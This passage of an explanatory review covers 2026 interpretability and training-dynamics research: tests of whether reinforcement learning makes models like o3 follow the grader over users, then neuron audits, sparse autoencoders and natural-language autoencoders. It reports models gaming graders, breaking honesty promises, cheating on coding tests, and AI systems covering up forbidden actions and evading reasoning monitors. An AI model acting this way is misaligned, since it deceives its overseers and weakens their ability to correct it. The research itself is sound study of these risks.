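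A reward-seeking model and an obedient one behave identically if the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, the researchers taught two copies of the same model that the grader and users prefer different things, by fine-tuning them on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards double quotation marks in code while users prefer single ones, and the other copy's documents said the reverse. None of the documents described how AI models respond to these preferences. If each copy then writes code in the style it was taught the grader rewards, the model is following the grader rather than the users.

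The documents had to give the grader and users opposite preferences. In an earlier attempt, they described only one authority, and models assumed that the others agreed with it. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, and reasoned that the leadership must endorse European law.

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for each version. In the o3 run, across 14 coding evaluations, the grader's influence relative to the other authorities tended to rise during training. Comparisons between the other authorities, such as users against leadership, changed little.

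A further test involved honesty. The model had made an explicit promise to be honest, and could complete its task only by breaking it. The documents stated either that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, or the reverse. The table gives the share of about 300 runs in which the model broke its promise:

| Point in the run | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
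|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of breaking the promise in the early version and multiplied them by about 68 in the late version. The documents made the late version honest when it believed honesty would score well, even though they also said the leadership wanted the task completed at all costs. They didn't teach it to be dishonest, since it already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate without any documents.

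The two o3 versions mentioned their graders in 30% to 32% of written reasoning on evaluations designed to elicit such mentions. Counting these mentions would therefore have revealed little of the change between the versions, which is a good argument for testing the effect of beliefs directly. A version of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests was also much more sensitive to the grader than the original. Its average shift in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

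The o3 run was for capabilities only and included no safety training, so these figures do not describe the o3 that the public used. They also apply mainly to coding, where tests make it unusually clear that the work is being graded. The researchers tried to match the documents for length, tone and variety, but the match may not have been perfect.

Reinforcement learning with checked answers may not always produce reward-seeking, either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same test on Olmo 3 from before and after this training and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project on a model with a different training history, so it doesn't contradict the o3 result.

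### Why reward-seeking might spread

A trait can become common during reinforcement learning only if responses that show it tend to score better, or if it accompanies something else that improves scores. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, provides a mathematical framework for measuring these pressures. The researchers tested the framework on several models and training set-ups. The post *Physics of RL* offers the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

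A simplified example shows why. Suppose a model can succeed at a task either through a habit specific to that task or by working out what the grader checks. Each habit starts 5 points ahead on the scale of token scores, which makes it about 150 times as probable as working out the checks. Each time a strategy succeeds, an update adds 0.01 to its score. Working out the checks gets 1,000 updates, and the habits share another 1,000. With only one task, both strategies gain 10 and the habit stays ahead. With 100 tasks, each habit gets only 10 updates and gains 0.1. Working out the checks is useful in every task, so it still gains 10 and ends up 4.9 ahead of each habit.

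*Physics of RL* supports the hypothesis with a more careful toy model. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the tasks must be before it dominates, and this threshold is roughly a straight line when variety is plotted against rarity on logarithmic scales. A comment on the post notes that this holds only if learning to think about the grader in one task makes the model do so in others. If the model learned a separate version for each task, variety would give reward-seeking no advantage.

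Training can reward a strategy only if the model already uses it occasionally. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* therefore focuses on the model before reinforcement learning, and describes how traits that start out stronger get further ahead. Chance can also matter. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained the same small model 60 times on the same prompts in the same order, letting it score its own answers. The runs produced different personas, including one that praised the Party and another that gave itself full marks. Zhong calls it a toy project, and self-scoring is an unusual source of reward, but the results show that the starting model and the prompts do not always determine the final persona.

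### What would tell the accounts apart

Persona selection and reward-seeking can both be true, because pretraining text is full of people who work for the grade, such as students who learn only what is on the exam and employees who behave well when the boss is watching. Reinforcement learning might have made o3 more like these people, in which case Højmark and colleagues found a change of character. Or it might have built a mechanism that tracks the grader whichever character is speaking. Their experiments can't distinguish these possibilities, because they measure what the model does when its beliefs change, and both possibilities predict the same results.

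An experiment on another model suggests that the two processes can work together. Researchers trained the model first on documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then with reinforcement learning on coding, and finally with safety training. Gurnee and colleagues read its J-space on 40 ordinary coding requests, at the word "I" that began the response. Words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" already appeared there after training on the documents alone. Reinforcement learning strengthened them, and safety training only partly weakened them. The documents seem to have given the Assistant a disposition that reinforcement learning then rewarded, although the lens readings don't show that these concepts caused the cheating.

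The vocabulary may be part of the difficulty. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, suggests describing models in terms of patterns, which are computations that influence a model's actions and gain or lose influence through selection. Both a whole character and a habit of checking for a grader could be such patterns. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* treats motivations as high-level features that a model uses to simulate personas, and that reinforcement learning can strengthen along with the model's outputs. These descriptions make the accounts easier to combine, but we can't tell from them where a particular pattern came from.

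Looking inside the network could help show whether the assistant's representation of its grader comes from pretraining or from reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents how easy a task is to cheat on, that this representation becomes more distinct during training, and that steering the model away from its representation of the grader changes its behaviour and lowers its reward. Researchers could look for the grader representation in the base model. If it is active there when a story describes a student trying to please an examiner, and changing it affects what the student does, the assistant probably reuses something from pretraining. If no method finds it there, reinforcement learning more likely built it.

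Another test would vary the two supposed causes separately. Researchers could pretrain several copies of a model, some with more stories about honest AI systems and others with more about scheming ones, then give each copy either narrow or varied reinforcement learning. If the choice of character matters most, the stories should largely determine how far each copy follows the grader. If selection during reinforcement learning matters most, varied training should make all the copies follow the grader more, whichever stories they were pretrained on.

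## How much of a whole model can be read: the 2026 neuron audits and the doubts about them

Each case so far explained one behaviour, such as adding two numbers or breaking a line, using the parts of the network found to matter for it. Explaining a whole model would require a general list of its parts and what each one does. Neurons are the obvious candidates, because the network's design already separates them. In late 2026 two groups reported that most neurons are readable, although much of the field had thought for several years that single neurons were too confusing to describe.

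### Why single neurons seemed unreadable

To find out what a neuron does, researchers usually collect the texts or images that activate it most and look for something they have in common. They often find no common feature. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic. A famous example, from an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Two studies from 2023 suggested that most neurons in language models were hard to interpret. OpenAI had GPT-4 write short explanations of about 307,000 neurons in a version of GPT-2. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the explanations captured more than half of the variance in activity for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. At Anthropic, a rater scored the interpretability of neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median score was 0, which meant the rater could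 not form any hypothesis about the neuron.

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. Suppose a network has only two numbers in which to store three features, and gives them directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

When several features are active, the network stores the sum of their vectors. A later component reads one feature by multiplying each number in that sum by the corresponding number in the feature's vector and adding the products.

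| Active features | Stored vector | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The unwanted readings are called interference. When only A is active, the network can remove the interference by treating negative readings as zero. When A and B are both active, each reads at half strength, and when all three are active, their readings cancel out. The scheme therefore works only if features rarely occur together. If each is independently active 5% of the time, two or more coincide in 0.7% of cases, compared with half of all cases if each is active half the time.

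A researcher who looked only at the first of the two stored numbers would find that all three features affect it, as with a polysemantic neuron. But a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. A network could store two features along (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), which are perpendicular and so do not interfere, and both features would still affect each number.

### Sparse autoencoders

If networks use superposition, researchers have to find the features' directions before they can study them. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, which learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation h as a sum of a few of them. Training minimises

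|h − sum over i of f_i × d_i|² + λ × sum over i of f_i

where d_i is the direction of feature i, f_i is its strength (never negative), and λ again sets the weight of the penalty that keeps most features at zero. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku used a similar loss, but it imitated the model's feed-forward blocks, whereas a sparse autoencoder reproduces its own input.

The penalty can produce features that the network doesn't have. In the example, A and B together give the vector (0.5, 0.87). Writing this as A plus B uses a total strength of 2, but a fourth dictionary direction along (0.5, 0.87) would need a strength of only 1. If A and B often occur together, the autoencoder may therefore learn a feature for "A and B", even though the network represents them separately.

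Barez and colleagues list other common failures. Some features never activate, and others duplicate each other. A general feature may stay inactive where a more specific one applies, and training from a different random start can produce different features.

Sparse autoencoders have still helped researchers find features that affect behaviour, including the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o, but they lose a lot of information. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a model's activations at one layer with the autoencoder's version usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. This damage can look small when measured by the loss. If the scaling exponent were 0.05, as in our earlier example, a tenfold cut in computation would raise a loss of 2.00 to only 2.24. Nanda replied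 that such conversions are difficult because the right scaling curve is hard to find, and guessed that the method could be useful anyway.

*Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*, published in 2025 by Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reported that simple probes on the model's activations worked better than sparse autoencoders for recognising harmful requests, for example. The team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

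### The argument that networks are "already clean"

In 2019 Nick Cammarata and Chris Olah found the circuit that introduced many researchers to superposition. In an image model, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later layers to recover. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that they misread the circuit, because no later layer reads that combination of neurons. He also knows of no other published circuit in which a feature is stored this way and later recovered.

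Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, also retrained InceptionV1, the image model behind much of the early evidence. In the original model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. In the retrained model, which had newer architectural features but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% were easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The neurons in smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, but did not combine unrelated ones. This is probably his best evidence, because superposition predicts that a network short of neurons will combine concepts that rarely occur together, whether or not they are related.

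He attributes most of the remaining confusion to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gradually extends its response to related patterns. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". The first and last patterns look unrelated to anyone who has not seen the step between them.

For language models, Cammarata counts the "poles" of neurons, because many newer models use neurons whose output can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Each neuron calculates two weighted sums, called the gate and the up value:

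activation = gate × sigmoid(gate) × up

A gate of 4 and an up value of −2 give an activation of −7.9, while a gate of −4 and the same up value give only 0.14. So the gate mostly determines whether the neuron is active, and the up value determines the sign. A positive activation adds the neuron's fixed vector to the residual stream and a negative one subtracts it, so the two signs, or poles, can have different functions.

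In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. About 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of weights.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so an auditor who includes weak activations will find more jobs. The same neuron seemed to have unrelated jobs until a closer look showed that it was often detecting that "boat" would come next. The auditing tool had missed this because it analyzed only the preceding text. Such corrections are reasonable, but each re-examination can make a neuron look more single-purpose, so an audit with rules fixed in advance would be more convincing.

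The 1.7% and 90% figures come from different models, tools and standards, so the increase does not measure a change in the neurons alone. In 2023 an explanation had to capture more than half of a neuron's variance, whereas in 2026 the neuron had to have one main job. Running the newer audit on GPT-2 would show how much of the difference comes from the method.

Even if every neuron had a single function, features would still overlap in the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons across its layers, and they all write to a 768-dimensional stream, so their vectors cannot all be perpendicular. Cammarata's evidence therefore supports studying neurons directly more strongly than it supports the idea that networks contain no superposition.

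Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the result, which makes tests by outsiders more important. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI had discussed acquiring the company or working with it, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's research.

### Removing weak activations

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), uses a more detailed method. It examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them.

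If a neuron's weak activations matter, a description of its strongest ones will miss much of what it does. To test this, Tigges and colleagues kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts at each layer and set the other 92.2% to zero. The loss rose by 2.9%. Assuming a scaling exponent of 0.05, training with a little over half of the computation would raise the loss by the same amount. The damage is therefore larger than it may seem from the 2.9% figure, but much smaller than what Bushnaq described for sparse autoencoders.

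The test also left one block untouched, the shared expert, which processes every token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule when the shared expert is included. If all the neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12% to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss.

The group then applied the 2.9% limit to 23 open models. These are the results for the four families without experts:

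| Family | Number of weights | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons (in Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5% with size), but they have so many more neurons that the number needed still rises. Explaining a single prediction therefore requires reading more neurons in a larger model. These counts do not contradict Cammarata's estimate that 90% of poles have one main job, and inneratom-ai plans to test that estimate separately.

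The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If an expert receives mostly legal text, for example, its neurons have fewer chances to respond to anything else. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead of the router and found neurons almost as selective. The group has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

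### Predicting when a neuron will activate

Tigges and colleagues define a neuron's function by its connections as well as by the text that activates it. They traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped similar patterns into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, one neuron had a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for "tornado".

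They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them, and tested the descriptions in several ways:

- **Detection:** a second model used the description to judge whether a passage would activate the neuron. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation:** the researchers switched off a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.
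- **Writing new text:** agents wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The simulation result is the most informative because it tests whether the description captures what the rest of the network uses from the neuron. Detection is an easier test, because a judge can tell a passage about Colorado from random text without knowing whether the neuron also responds to Utah. Using passages about similar subjects would make it harder.

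The choice of text also matters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) asks for tests on nonsense, on attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and on patterns that a model must learn from its prompt. For example, a neuron cannot have a job specific to an invented name such as "Dorvek" if that name was not in the training text. If descriptions written from ordinary text also predicted neurons' activity on such unusual text, they would be more useful for explaining unexpected behaviour.

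### What a neuron adds to the output

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic used the J-lens to turn what a neuron adds to the residual stream into words. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to text about both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. In both cases the neuron makes "John" more likely, but an automated description of the texts that activate it does not mention the name.

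Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Earlier work had suggested that each layer might use its own code, which would make it harder to connect neurons in different layers.

Facts were spread across more neurons. The researchers usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented related concepts. A person could therefore read the neurons involved in recalling a fact without finding a single one that stores it.

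The 1% and Goodfire's 90% measure different things, so the first does not confirm the second. A neuron can have one meaning in a legal text and another in a recipe without contributing both concepts at once. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* distinguishes several criteria for whether a neuron has one meaning, including whether it responds to a coherent set of inputs and whether it has a single causal role. The "John" neuron arguably fails the first of these and passes the second.

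In a second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons, which need no extra training, to detect harmful text and to steer models. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did.

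Older image models remain a counterexample. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons gave a less complete and less understandable account of AlexNet than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. This fits Cammarata's view that architecture affects readability, but also means researchers have to check the claim for each kind of network.

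### From readable neurons to a long answer

Even an accurate description of every neuron would not explain how a model writes a proof. By inneratom-ai's count, the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons per token, so a 500-token answer would involve about 143 million activations. A list of 143 million descriptions would be no easier to understand than the computation. We would also need to know which neurons influenced which others, and which of those influences changed the answer.

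Correct descriptions of neurons do not always identify the algorithm a model uses. In the dispute about addition, for example, a neuron that favours answers ending in 5 fits both accounts. Neuron audits also leave out attention heads, which determine what information reaches each position.

Researchers can connect neurons into a circuit for narrow tasks. About 100 neurons are enough to control whether a verb agrees with its subject, though this is only a choice between two forms of one word. Attribution graphs connect features on more varied prompts, but Lindsey and colleagues found them satisfying only about a quarter of the time.

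A longer explanation would need larger units than neurons, and researchers haven't agreed on what those units should be. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) argues in *Slouching Towards Interpretability* that the field still lacks a clear account of what a circuit is and where one ends. Without one, two researchers could divide the same computation differently and have no good way to choose between their versions.

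### Plausible explanations of random networks

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found parts of its brain that seemed to predict the people's emotions. The researchers had deliberately run many statistical tests without correcting for how many they ran. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests on pure noise produce about 50 false discoveries.

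*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar failures in research on neural networks. One demonstration used BERT, an older language model, with random weights, so it had learned nothing. When the network was given 300 sentences from film reviews, some of its activations still correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance.

Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations, but the probe succeeds for a different reason. A random network still produces different activations for different words, so a probe can learn to recognise the effects of "awful" or "wonderful". That information comes from the input, and the network has not computed anything about sentiment.

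The same problem affects other tools. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies in which sparse autoencoders found apparently interpretable features in random transformers, and methods for identifying circuits produced explanations of random networks. Therefore, even if the examples that activate a feature clearly share a theme, this is weak evidence that training created the feature.

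Researchers can control for this by repeating the analysis on a network with the same architecture but random weights. For example, if a probe is 85% accurate on the trained network and 75% accurate on the random one, training can account for only the extra 10 points. In the paper's tests of probes, this comparison eliminated some false discoveries and substantially reduced other effects. Li and colleagues had used such a control in their Othello study. Their probes did far worse on an untrained network, so the board representation depended on training.

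Researchers can use more selective controls to answer narrower questions. They can randomise one block to see whether a finding depends on it, or test a partly trained network to see when in training the finding appears.

Tigges and colleagues compared neurons to random directions in the same network. This tests whether neurons are better units than other directions, but testing whether training makes them readable would require a network with random weights. That control seems especially useful for the detection test, since even a neuron in a random network might respond strongly to one particular word. The simulation test is harder to pass by accident, because a random network makes no useful predictions and switching off one of its neurons therefore does no damage that a description could repair.

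Even with random controls, removing a mechanism may not show whether the model uses it, because a trained network may contain several mechanisms that each produce the same answer. Suppose either of Haiku's two routes from "Dallas" to "Austin" would be enough by itself. Removing one would then leave the answer unchanged, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model had not used it. Removing each route separately and then both together would reveal the overlap, but only if the researcher knew about both.

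### Translating activations into sentences

Another approach is to have a model describe its activations in ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model to work together. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training minimises

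average of |h − activation reconstructed from the description of h|²

The verbalizer is trained by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error, and the reconstructor by gradient descent. The researchers first trained both on summaries of text, because the verbalizer otherwise wrote nonsense. They measured success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always guesses the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. This fraction was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after this first stage and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

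This loss doesn't require the description to be true, or even understandable. For instance, the two copies could develop a private code in which the order of the sentences carries information. To check for this, the researchers shuffled the points in the descriptions, paraphrased them and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

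The descriptions contain many invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training. People can catch such mistakes by reading the text, but they can't check a claim about what a model suspects or plans that way. The verbalizer is a language model and could invent a plausible thought just as easily.

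Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about specific details, and that claims repeated at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to determine whether an individual claim was true.

Interventions are a better check. When Claude Opus 4.6 was finishing the couplet about a carrot, the description at the end of the first line mentioned "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit and its rhymes in the description with a mouse and its rhymes, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activations. The intervention succeeded only about half of the time, making the model end its line with "mouse" or "house".

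That edit might have worked only by promoting the word "mouse". Another experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but hidden instructions said that even numbers earned a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting difference, the model gave odd numbers more often. The edit contained no new number for the model to repeat, so the result is good evidence that the descriptions captured something that influenced the model's choice.

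Natural language autoencoders are probably most useful for suggesting explanations that researchers can test by other means. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated a foreign-language prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

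### Two teams change their aims

Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering. Neel Nanda and his colleagues now choose problems that matter for AI safety and measure progress on tasks with clear results. They begin with simple methods, such as prompting and probes, and develop new ones only when those fail. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda says that full understanding "hasn't really panned out". He thinks models are too messy for researchers to understand them well enough to give the strong guarantees that some people want.

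Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real targets and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to this behaviour. Written reasoning may also become less useful for monitoring. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

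Neither team's decision shows that complete reverse engineering is impossible. DeepMind's team considers it unrealistic, Anthropic's has found more urgent work, and Cammarata thinks the prospects are better than he had feared. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that researchers can rarely predict how a major discovery will become useful, and doubts that Newton or Darwin could have done so before developing their theories. This is a good reason for some researchers to keep working on the basic science, but Newton and Darwin are memorable because they succeeded, and many ambitious programmes never produced a successful theory.
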